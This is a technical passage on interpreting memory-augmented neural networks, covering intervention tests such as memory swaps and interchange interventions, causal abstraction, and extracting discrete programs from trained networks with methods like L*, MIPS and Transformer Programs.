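A machine may also use its memory to carry out the wrong procedure. In one bAbI puzzle, Lily is a frog, Bernhard is a frog and Bernhard is yellow, and the machine must give Lily's colour. Franke and colleagues noticed that a machine could often succeed by naming a colour that the story repeats. This gives the right answer in 3,449 of 9,000 training stories and has an even chance of doing so in another 1,370. With a one-in-four guess on the rest, the machine would get about 58% right without inferring an animal's colour from its species.

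The machines were right about 48% of the time. Pretraining on stories that never repeat a colour or an animal cut the best design's error from 52.6% to zero. The repeated colours had probably kept training from reaching the intended solution, but nobody checked whether the machines were counting colours.

### Four interventions

To find out what an answer depends on, a tester has to change something inside the machine and let the run continue. Four such changes, in increasing order of how much they can show, are:

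1. Blank the memory. When the answer is due, replace the read vectors with zeros.
2. Freeze the controller's state. Just before the query, set the controller's recurrent state to the one recorded at the same step of a run on different data, and leave the memory alone.
3. Swap a stored row. Copy one row from another run into this one and predict the new answer.
4. Force a different operation. Set a gate or read mode by hand and predict the new answer.

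If the answer stays the same when a read is replaced with zeros, the machine didn't need that read. A changed answer is harder to interpret, since the controller may fail only because it has never received a read of all zeros. Replacing the read with its average over many runs is less disruptive. La Rosa and colleagues kept the reads but removed the controller's direct contribution to the output, and found that most of the accuracy remained.

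The second test replaces the controller's state with its state from another run. The last read vector must also come from that other run, because the controller receives it as an input. If the answer still follows the original run's data, that data must have arrived through the memory.

A failure here is ambiguous because a recurrent state often holds more than stored data. In *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained an ordinary recurrent network to add decimal numbers digit by digit. Only the carry has to pass from one step to the next, but ten neurons stayed active, and the only one with a clear meaning represented the carry. When they gave the network a separate feedforward layer for the calculation, two recurrent neurons stayed active and both dealt with the carry. Replacing the whole recurrent state would disrupt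 a calculation in the first network but only a stored carry in the second.

### A swap on a lookup task

Suppose a machine receives two labelled numbers, then a label, and must return that label's number. In run A it stores red 2 in row 1 and blue 7 in row 2. In run B it stores red 9 and blue 4 in the same rows. The query in both runs is "red", and the machine correctly answers 2 in run A and 9 in run B.

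The tester now reruns A and changes the memory just before the query. Here is what run A should return under four hypotheses:

| What the machine does when asked for red | Red's row comes from run B | Blue's row comes from run B | Run A's two rows trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the row labelled red and returns its number | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Returns a number kept in the controller | 2 | 2 | 2 |
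| Returns the number in row 1, whatever its label | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Averages the number in red's row with one kept in the controller | 5.5 | 2 | 2 |

The first swap reveals a full or partial bypass, but it can't distinguish looking up a row by its label from reading row 1 whatever its label. Trading places can distinguish them. The blue swap is a control, since no hypothesis in the table predicts that it will change the answer. If the answer does change, either the read mixes in blue's row or swapping itself disturbs the machine.

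For the fourth test, the tester asks for red twice and sets the read mode to "forward" on the second request. The machine wrote blue straight after red, so the second answer should be 7 if it depends on the read. With an operation bank, the tester might force SUB where the gate chose ADD. On operands of 0.6 and 0.3, the register should then hold 0.30 instead of 0.90, and every later step that uses it should change too. The forced operation has to give a different result from the original, so replacing AND with MUL would be useless in Silva's bank, where both give the same result.

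The third test is an *interchange intervention*, which fixes variables to the values they would take on a different input (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Its advantage over blanking is that the machine produces the swapped value on some input. It also lets the tester predict a particular new answer, whereas blanking lets them predict only damage. The usual score, *interchange-intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps, over many pairs of runs, after which the machine gives the predicted answer.

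A swap can fail even if the controller uses the memory. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspected that their DNC used a different key for each sequence. If a machine's keys change from run to run, it may be unable to read a row from run B in run A. Choosing two runs that differ in a single number reduces this risk. A swap between two block-puzzle runs would test the 2016 claim that the DNC had stored a plan.

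### A program inferred without interventions

In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) wanted to do more than guess a program from a plot of one run. They gave the same kind of recurrent controller either an NTM-style table or a stack, and trained both machines to reverse sequences of up to five random vectors. Both generalized to longer sequences in tests that went up to ten vectors. From averages over 500 runs, they inferred that the table machine writes the vectors to successive rows starting at row 17, wraps around at the end of its 20-row table, and then reads backwards. The stack machine pushes each vector onto the stack and then pops them off.

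They also tried arithmetic such as 8 + 6 × 3 / 2 − 4, where "/" means the remainder after division and the machine keeps only the last digit of each intermediate result. Only the machine with the stack generalized to expressions with more than the 14 additions and subtractions allowed in training.

To check an inferred program, researchers took the contents of one memory cell at the same step in all 500 runs and labelled each with the value the program would have stored there. They then plotted the contents in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. They counted clear clusters of equal labels as support for the inferred program. When they deliberately used wrong labels, the labels were mixed together in the plot.

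The clusters are good evidence that the cell holds the value, but, like a probe, they can't show that the machine uses it. This matters most for the arithmetic program, which keeps five variables in the controller as well as a stack in memory. The published clusters cover only the memory.

Swapping memory contents between runs would partly test whether the recorded operations produced the answer. According to the inferred program, the stack holds "6 ×" after the machine has read 8 + 6 ×. If a tester replaces this with "7 ×" from another run, the program should compute 7 × 3 = 21, keep the last digit, 1, divide it by 2 to get a remainder of 1, and reach 8 + 1 − 4 = 5, instead of the 4 from the unaltered run. If the answer stays at 4, the machine must have kept the 6 somewhere else, probably in the controller.

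### The right operation for the wrong reason

Even if the recorded operations did produce the answer, the model may have selected them based on something irrelevant. Neural Programmer, a 2017 model, answers questions about a table by choosing four operations and the columns they apply to. To find the lowest scorer, for example, it can take the minimum of the score column and print the name. It learned from correct answers without seeing correct programs. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied which words in a question determine the model's choices.

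They used *integrated gradients*, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It compares the input x with an uninformative baseline x′, here an empty question, and gives each input number the credit

credit(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × average of ∂F/∂x(i) on the straight line from x′ to x

where F is the model's probability for its choice. The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′). If F were simply x(1)·x(2), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, each input would get a credit of 0.5.

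For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals", the model dropped the last row of the table, took the first remaining row and printed its nation. The word "gold" had triggered the operation "first". The answer was right only because the table happened to list nations in order of gold medals. A program that matched the question would have selected the row with the highest number in the gold column.

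The trace is faithful here, because the model really did take the first row. Someone who reads it closely could spot the mistake, but someone who checks only the answer couldn't. Mudrakarta and colleagues measured how common such dependence is by changing the input to the trained model, which started from 33.5% accuracy:

| Change to the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| Remove words such as "a", "at" and "the" | 28.5% |
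| Use altered versions of the tables, to test reliance on row order | 23% |
| Add "in not a lot of words" before the question | 20.6% |
| Add the same phrase after the question | 10.0% |
| Combine four phrases that contain trigger words | 3.3% |
| Combine two phrases without trigger words | 27.1% |

Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% under several attacks combined, where a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every attack. The figures are often quoted without this definition. The most harmful single phrase lowered accuracy to 10.0%. The control combined fewer phrases, which gave the model fewer chances to fail. Still, each control phrase on its own left accuracy between 29.5% and 32.3%, so the trigger words clearly matter.

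The model also produced programs when the question was empty, using only the table. On average, about 37% of the operations it chose for real questions matched those in these default programs. Swapping values in the table would confirm that the answer depends on the selected row, but finding out why the model selected that row requires changing the question or the row order.

### Modules that don't do what their names say

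Neural Programmer's operations have fixed definitions, but in a *neural module network* the modules are themselves trained, and a program supplies only their names and order. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, such a network might compare the count of `find[dogs]` with the count of `filter[black](find[dogs])`. Training rewards only the final answer, so the program may not be the explanation it looks like.

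In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) compared the modules' outputs with what a person would expect. Experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected for 536 examples from NLVR2, a collection of sentences about pairs of photographs. The networks received correct programs, so any error came from the modules. The modules were scored by F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that were right with the share of right boxes that were selected. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the modules could only choose among boxes proposed by another system.

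The most accurate module network answered 71.2% of the examples correctly, with an F1 of 0.11. In one example, `find[dogs]` missed a dog because it had already performed the operation meant for `filter`. The counting module was partly responsible for the problem. It had access to the picture's features, so it could learn to perform the other modules' operations, and training then did little to make those modules learn their own.

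Subramanian and colleagues made three changes. They used a simpler counting module that received only the selected boxes, with their probabilities and overlaps. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each module, so that `find[car]` in "red car" couldn't use the word "red" to select only red cars, and pretrained `find` and `filter` on labelled objects. F1 rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell to 68.7%. The gain in F1 is large and the loss of accuracy is small, but an F1 of 0.47 is still far too low to trust the program as a record of what the network computed.

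Modules that behave as named don't always generalize better. The least faithful picture network tended to do best on programs that were longer or combined differently than those in training. But a network that answered questions about text improved from 32.3 to 78.3 F1 on unfamiliar comparisons when its modules were also trained on their intermediate outputs.

These scores test whether a module produced the expected output, but not whether the next module used it. A counting module that has direct access to the picture could ignore correct boxes. A tester could detect this by replacing the boxes with those from another example while keeping the picture the same.

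### Do weightings explain answers?

Read weightings are a form of attention, and natural language processing researchers have argued over whether attention explains a model's answers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights in text models often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They also found that they could replace the weights with very different ones, keep the rest of the model fixed, and get nearly the same prediction.

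Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights invented for one example at a time are not a real alternative, because the model would never have produced them. They trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention. They found such models, but the weights were less useful than the originals when used in a simpler network. On some datasets, fixed equal weights worked just as well as learned ones, so learned attention could explain little about the predictions there. They also argued that an explanation can be useful even if others are possible.

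The same ambiguity can occur in a memory read. If three rows hold 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the weighting (0.5, 0.5, 0) averages the first two rows and returns 0.5, the same value that (0, 0, 1) returns by reading only the third. The controller receives the same input in both cases, so the answer is the same even though the log records different rows.

Jain and Wallace's objection is strong against blurred reads and much weaker against sharp ones. With 256 rows of 64 numbers each, a given read vector imposes 64 equations on the 256 weights, and their fixed sum imposes one more. Weights spread over all the rows can therefore change in many ways without changing the read vector. If all the weight is on one row, another weighting gives the same result only if some weighted average of the other rows equals that row, which is unlikely unless the memory contains duplicates.

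Both sides also suggest tests for a DNC. The tester can force a different read weighting and see whether the answer changes, then check whether any lookup key or link could have produced that weighting. Retraining the DNC with equal weights in place of every read weighting would show whether the task needs selective reads. Even a weighting concentrated on one location shows only where the read vector came from, and the controller may ignore that vector.

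### If the mapping can be anything

Swapping a whole row is easy because the table divides the memory into rows, but the controller's state has no such divisions. To test whether the state contains, say, a running total, researchers usually train a mapping that rewrites it as a new list of numbers. They then swap the part that supposedly holds the total and map the result back.

This is an application of *causal abstraction*, the idea that a machine implements an algorithm if interventions on the two correspond. In the formulation that Geiger and colleagues use, the requirement is

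τ(result of the machine after intervention i) = result of the algorithm after the matching intervention

where τ translates the machine's states into the algorithm's variables. In the lookup example, τ would read the number out of red's row.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under a few assumptions, that if the learned mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it.

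If each of the network's states identifies its input, a complicated enough mapping can work out the input from the state, compute whatever the proposed algorithm would hold at that point, and select a state that leads to the required answer. The mapping then runs the algorithm, and the network does little more than label each input.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. Their language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a powerful mapping, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random parameters, which can't do the task. In a separate test on small networks, accuracy for one of three proposed algorithms stayed near 50% with every mapping,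 which they attribute to the limited capacity of their mapping.

One answer is to test the mapping on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' own mapping failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Their theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but that mapping could be extremely overfitted, and the theorem doesn't show whether a mapping learned from some inputs will work on others. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which mappings to allow.

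Another answer is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations of the state. In Sutter and colleagues' language experiment, these came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear mappings find false pathways, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Plain rotations missed meaningful structure in harder tasks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable sits.

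In a DNC, the objection barely applies to swaps of whole rows, because the tester fixes the mapping in advance and trains nothing. It applies fully to swaps of the controller's state and to any swap that uses a learned decoder to change part of a row. There, the tester should fit the mapping on some labels and numbers, freeze it, and predict the answers for others. The tester also needs to run the same procedure on an untrained machine as a control. If the score is just as high there, it comes from the mapping rather than from anything the machine learned.

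### Trying the tests on a machine with a known program

Jonas and Kording demonstrated a further weakness of blanking in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They ran three games on a simulation of the type of processor used in the Atari and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the other two.

The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed, among the games tested, do not specialize in that game, though a neuroscientist who found such a pattern in a brain might conclude that the parts involved did. The transistors belong to simple components such as adders, which any program may use, and a fourth game could easily have needed them too. Damaging them had a real and repeatable effect, but that effect did not reveal their function. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a row or module specializes in a task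 because that task needs it and another doesn't.

The researchers could recognize the error only because they already knew how the processor worked. The differentiable Atari emulator is a similar test case, but a small memory machine would be closer to a DNC. A tester could build two versions of the lookup machine by hand. The first would return the number from the labelled row. The second would read the same row with the same sharp weighting but take its answer from a copy in the controller. Both would produce the same memory trace, so a method that concludes both answers came from the memory read would fail the test.

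## Extracting a discrete program from the trained network

Unlike a trace, which describes one run of a machine, a discrete program describes every run, so people can read it, execute it without the network and try to prove things about it. Kant wrote in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) that researchers could rarely, if ever, extract such a program from a neural network, and that this made it impossible to guarantee how the network would handle larger inputs. A few groups had already extracted programs by then, and several have since, but mostly from small networks on small tasks.

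### Turning states into a table

The general procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and save the controller's state at every step.
2. Group similar states, so that a finite number of groups covers them all.
3. For each group and each possible input, record what the machine did and which group its next state fell into.
4. Merge groups that behave alike, and look for a shorter way to write the table.
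5. Run the program and the network on new inputs, including longer ones, and compare them.

A hypothetical NTM copies strings of bits. It receives the bits one at a time, followed by an end marker, and must then output the same string. A tester runs it on strings of up to eight bits and finds that the controller's states form three tight groups. Group A occurs at the start and after a 0, group B after a 1, and group C after the end marker.

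| Group | What arrives | Action | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | write 0, advance | A |
| A | 1 | write 1, advance | B |
| A | end marker | return to the start | C |
| B | 0 | write 0, advance | A |
| B | 1 | write 1, advance | B |
| B | end marker | return to the start | C |
| C | 0 from memory | output 0, advance | C |
| C | 1 from memory | output 1, advance | C |
| C | a blank row | stop | – |

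The rows for A and B are identical, so the tester can merge the two groups. The resulting program has two states, "store" and "recall", and is essentially the one Graves and colleagues inferred from head movements in 2014.

The table needs only two states for strings of any length because its memory moves are named actions and its states don't include the memory's contents. If they did, the machine would need a different state for every string it might have to repeat, which is 1,024 states for ten bits and over a million for twenty.

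The operation names in an extracted program are idealizations. An NTM's soft shifts only approximate "advance", and in the 2014 test on 120 vectors the machine output one vector twice, which the extracted program would never do. A tester therefore has to check in the trace that each weighting is sharp enough for its name to be accurate.

The table can reveal a bad grouping. If the same group and input sometimes lead to "advance" and sometimes to "return to the start", the group contains states that the controller treats differently, and the tester has to split it.

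A table without conflicts can still be wrong about longer inputs. Suppose the controller's state also contains a number that grows by 0.01 with each stored bit, and the machine switches to recalling once this number passes 0.5. On strings of up to eight bits the number never exceeds 0.08, so the grouping ignores it. The extracted program copies strings of any length, but the machine fails on strings longer than about 50 bits. One version of Silva's processor likewise made errors only in long programs.

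### Agreement with the network and correctness on the task

In this last example, the program is correct on a string of 60 bits but disagrees with the network. A program can also agree with the network and be incorrect, because it reproduces the network's mistakes. Someone who plans to run the program in place of the network needs it to be correct, but if the network will stay in use, the program should match what the network does, including its mistakes.

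High agreement between an extracted program and the network is weak evidence of a good extraction when the network is accurate. If the network is right on 98% of inputs, a programmer who has never looked at it can write a correct program for the task, and that program will agree with the network on 98% of inputs. The other 2% are much more informative, since a program that accurately describes the network should make the same mistakes.

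### Automata from queries and counterexamples

The oldest extraction methods apply to recurrent networks without external memory. Such a network reads a string letter by letter and then accepts or rejects it. The extracted program is a *finite automaton*, which has a fixed list of states, a next state for every combination of state and letter, and a label marking each state as accepting or rejecting.

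The hard part is grouping the network's states. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the state into equal intervals. For a state of 50 numbers, even two intervals per number give 2⁵⁰ groups, or about a million billion. Another approach is to use a standard clustering algorithm, but someone has to choose the number of clusters in advance, and too few will merge states that should be separate.

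*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a method that avoids both problems. The method starts with all the states in one group. It makes the first split deliberately fine, then adds one group at a time, only when an input shows that the grouping is too coarse.

The method builds on L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether the network accepts a given string. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton is right and, if it isn't, returns a *counterexample*, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

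Suppose the network accepts strings with an even number of 1s. L* first tries the empty string, which the network accepts. The network also accepts 0 but rejects 1, so the automaton needs a second state. From that state, a 0 leads to another rejected string (10) and a 1 leads back to an accepted one (11). Every state now has a next state for every letter, so L* proposes this automaton.

To answer a membership query, one only has to run the network. An equivalence query is much harder because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the proposal with a second, rougher automaton, which they build from the grouped network states:

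1. Explore both automata from the start, one letter at a time. If the network and the proposal disagree about a string, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.
2. Look for two strings that lead to the same group of network states but to different states of the proposal. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its data, so no two of its states are duplicates. Some ending must therefore exist that the proposal accepts after one string and rejects after the other.
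3. Run the network on both strings with that ending attached. If the network contradicts the proposal, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the two strings really do need different states, so split the group.
4. Start again with the new proposal or the new grouping, until the two automata match or time runs out.

Every counterexample is real, because the network classified the string. A final match between the two automata is less conclusive, since both could differ from the network on a string that neither search reached.

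The method recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, it recovered the exact target language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. Equal intervals did far worse on the networks where Weiss and colleagues tried them, often producing automata with over 60,000 states that were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

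Balanced parentheses are a harder case, because no finite automaton can track unlimited nesting. The networks had trained on strings nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton L* proposed handled nesting to a fixed depth, and each counterexample led L* to propose one that went a level deeper, up to eight. Searching for counterexamples with random strings instead reached only depth two or three. Clustering didn't produce a correct automaton for any depth. For a controller with an external stack, a short table with "push" and "pop" as named actions would cover every depth, just as "advance" covers every length in the copying example.

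Near the end of one of these extractions, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that this network accepted 25.net and 5x.nem, which don't contain an @ sign. After three minutes, L* had proposed an automaton with 134 states, but the automaton did hardly better than chance on the training strings. The extraction failed to describe this network but exposed errors that testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues found such cases annoyingly frequent.

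### Reading a circuit from a memory machine

*Neural Random-Access Machines* (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015) describes the neural random-access machine (NRAM), which has an external memory and a bank of 14 operations, including READ, WRITE, ADD, MIN and INC, which adds one. At each step, the controller chooses the inputs of every operation from the registers and the results of earlier operations, then chooses what each register should hold next. Together these choices form a circuit. During training the choices are soft, and each register or memory cell holds a weight for each whole number from 0 to M − 1, where M is the number of memory cells.

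The controller receives only one number from each register, the weight on the value zero. In a hardened machine, this number is 0 or 1. If the controller is also feedforward, it has no state of its own, so a machine with four registers can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 circuits. A tester can list all of them without grouping any states. Kurach and colleagues suggested storing this list to make the machine faster, and it is also a complete description of the controller.

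They published the log of a small machine that copies an array. The array 2, 10, 6, 8, 9 occupies addresses 1 to 5, and the copy should start at address 6. The machine uses one circuit to set up its registers in step 1 and another circuit for every later step:

| Step | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 from address 1 | 2 to address 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 from address 1 | 2 to address 6 |
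| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 from address 2 | 10 to address 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 from address 2 | 10 to address 7 |

The repeated circuit amounts to two lines, with both registers in the second line changing at the same time:

memory[r₄ + r₂] ← memory[r₄]

r₃, r₄ ← r₄, r₃ + 1

Register r₂ holds the distance from the array to its copy. The values of r₄ are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, so the machine copies every element twice, which works but isn't how a human programmer would write it.

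The circuit also works for longer arrays. Only a MIN operation could interfere, by stopping r₄ from rising, and it can't do that while r₃ is smaller than r₂. In this task the copy always starts right after the array, so r₂ equals the array's length. By the time r₃ reaches that value, every element has been copied. Kurach and colleagues manually analysed the circuits for copying an array and for adding one to each element, and concluded that both work at any length if the machine has enough steps, though they tested them only up to length 50.

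The hardened machine produced the same outputs as the soft one on six of the ten tasks. On the other four, which involved linked lists, merging sorted arrays and walking down a binary tree, its error was at least 70%, although the soft machine's training error was at most 1%. The soft machine evidently relied on blends for these four tasks, so its top choices alone form a different and much worse program. Some other discrete program might do what the blends do, but hardening won't produce it.

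### From hidden states to Python

MIPS automates the whole procedure, from training a recurrent network to writing Python code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, designed it for tasks on lists of bits or whole numbers. It works as follows:

1. Search for the smallest network that reaches 100% test accuracy.
2. Simplify its parameters. Many sets of parameters give identical behaviour, because a change of coordinates in the hidden state can be undone when the network reads that state. MIPS looks for a simple version and rounds any parameter within 0.01 of a whole number.
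3. Group the hidden states and label the groups with whole numbers or bits.
4. Tabulate the next label and the output, then search for short formulas that reproduce the tables.
5. Put the formulas into a Python loop.

To find whole-number labels, MIPS checks whether the groups lie on a regular grid. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS labels the groups 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the number of groups is a power of two, MIPS can label them with combinations of bits instead. It tries every possible assignment (24 for four groups) and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

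For the addition of two binary numbers, the states formed four groups, which MIPS read as an output bit and a carry bit. It extracted these rules, where x and y are the next digits of the two numbers:

output ← carry XOR x XOR y

carry ← 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

XOR returns 1 when its two input bits differ. The procedure is the usual method of adding column by column and carrying.

Labeling states with whole numbers keeps the program finite when a plain table would be infinite. A network that computes a running total needs a new state for every new total, but the formula "total + input" covers them all. The formula also extrapolates beyond the recorded totals, where it may be wrong. The NTM that failed to count past eleven repetitions is a possible example. If it stored the count as a magnitude, as Graves and colleagues guessed, its states for one to ten repetitions might well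 have been evenly spaced. The rule "add one after each repetition" would then fit every recorded state but still be wrong about the twelfth repetition.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so the other 30 are failures of extraction. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 tasks from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Because the networks were also perfect in testing, each correct program gave the same outputs as its network on the test inputs, but the scores don't show whether the two match on other inputs.

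Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons why MIPS failed. On some tasks, noise distorted the grid and left a few wrong numbers in the tables. MIPS then found no formula that fitted, although a person could see the rule in the same table. On others, such as reporting the most frequent number so far, the networks stored continuous quantities, so their states didn't form a finite set of groups and there was no table to simplify.

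### Transformers that convert to code

Extraction is easier if the network has to resemble a program from the start. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer so that they could always translate the trained network into Python. Each attention unit in a Transformer Program writes to its own named variable, whereas the attention units in an ordinary transformer all add their results to one shared vector.

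An attention unit reads one variable at the current position and another variable at every position. A learned table lists, for each value of the first variable, the one value of the second that counts as a match. The unit then copies a third variable from the closest matching position. Other units count the matches. The network's feedforward layers become lookup tables. Training starts with soft choices and gradually lowers the temperature until they are nearly discrete.

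In one small task, the program must output the number that followed the current letter earlier in the sequence. After a1b2b2a, the right answer is 1. The learned program combined two units. The first copies the preceding token to each position, so that every number is stored with the letter before it. The second finds a number stored with the current letter and outputs it. The program made no errors on a held-out test set.

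Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven algorithmic tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Accuracy was above 99% on five of the tasks and lowest, at 75.69%, on ranking tokens by how often they occur. It fell on longer inputs. They mostly blame training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand that training failed to find.

The code was also not very tidy. One sorting program took about 300 lines, not counting the weights of the classifier that picks the answers. One of its units checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, then raises the score of whichever it finds. This is a rule of thumb about where numbers tend to end up after sorting, and the program adds up the results of many such rules.

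Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested how far this approach has got by October 2026. The accuracies above count individual tokens, so Lee and colleagues also counted whole answers. These are some results for the best programs from their initial training runs:

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
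| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The addition problems used numbers of at most two digits. After changes to the training data and the network, the best addition program got the whole answer right on 76.30% of problems.

Hardening remains a problem even in a network designed for it. Partway through one training run on addition, the soft network got 90.50% of answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16%. The two scores treat filler tokens slightly differently, but that can't account for such a large gap. Further training with harder choices lowered the soft network's score to 56.12%. Training had found a good blend of choices, but neither rounding it nor gradually hardening it produced an equally good discrete program.

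Reading the code does help explain some errors. One program labels each item in a list with the number of times it occurs. It made no errors on its sampled test set, but given a list of seven 4s, it answered 6 at every position. The code shows that it counted seven correctly but had no 7 among its possible answers, because none of the training examples needed it. When Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, all five were correct on each of the 335,922 permitted inputs.

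The program for ranking by frequency is much harder to understand. It has over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 attention units and lookup tables. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a unit that correctly counts four 4s. Without this unit, 3 would score higher than 4, by 15.894 to 15.797. The classifier multiplies the count by a learned weight for each answer, which lowers the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so 4 wins.

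This explains one mistake on one input. A retrained program answered 4, 1, 1 instead, again because it counted correctly but had unhelpful weights. Lee and colleagues did not recover the full algorithm of either program. Converting a network to Python makes its computation explicit, but a person may still be unable to say what algorithm it follows.

### Several programs that fit

A successful extraction may not be the only one possible. Michaud and colleagues show two programs that MIPS extracted for adding up the last five numbers in a list. The tidy one keeps those numbers in five variables and adds them. The other starts its variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates them with lines such as "new a = −b + c + 190".

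The two programs are equivalent. If the input is a single 1 followed by zeros, the untidy program outputs 1 for five steps, and then all its variables return to their starting values. Its updates only add and subtract, so the effects of separate inputs add up, and it must return the sum of the last five numbers for any list. The programs use different coordinates for the same calculation because MIPS simplified the parameters in one case and not in the other.

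In other cases the rival programs have different logic. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR on two bits. The network was small enough for them to list every part that computes XOR by itself, and they found 85. For each part, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

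The same recorded values can support two readings, depending on the threshold used to interpret them. Suppose a neuron takes two input bits and outputs 0.1 when both are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. It computes OR if outputs above 0.3 count as "true", and AND if the threshold is 0.7.

Interchange interventions did not identify which algorithm the network ran. Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. The median number of gate readings also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

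These networks have no memory table or named operations, so the figures don't apply directly to a DNC. However, the calculations in a DNC's controller can be ambiguous in the same way.

Méloux and colleagues note that one can take a pragmatic view and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help to control it. Someone who needs only the outputs doesn't have to decide between two programs that agree on every permitted input. If the programs agree only on the recorded inputs, the tester should look for an input on which they differ and run the network on it. In the copying example, one program might recall bits until it reaches a blank row, and another might count the bits as it stores them and recall that many. They behave identically as long as the memory starts out blank. To tell them apart, the tester can put an extra 1 in the row after the string and see whether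 the network outputs it.

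## Establishing that the program is right on inputs never run

A program for long addition can score well on random tests and still be wrong. When two binary numbers are added, a column passes a carry along only if exactly one of its two digits is 1, which happens half the time in random numbers. A carry therefore travels through 20 given consecutive columns about once in a million cases, and through 30 about once in a billion. A machine that drops every carry after it has travelled through 20 columns would still get practically every random problem right.

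A trained network can pass nearly all random tests and still fail on a particular kind of input. Kaiser and Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). This network lays out the whole input at once and applies the same few local operations to it as many times as the input is long. It learned to multiply long binary numbers from examples. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever also trained it to add. Their models solved over 99% of random test problems far longer than those in training, with a single wrong digit counting as a failure. But the models typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places.

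Adding hard cases to the training data didn't solve this. The training problems had 20 digits, so no carry could travel more than 20 places. The retrained models usually handled carries of 20 places but not carries of 30.

In decimal addition, a column passes a carry along only if its digits sum to 9, a one in ten chance. Most models stopped working reliably after six places. Price and colleagues trained a decimal model 1,121 times from different random starting points. The carry length at which a model began to fail more than half the time was between 7 and 9 places for 94% of the models, at least 33 for 5.5%, and 112 for the best one. By a rough extrapolation, finding a model that manages 1,000 places would take 200 million attempts.

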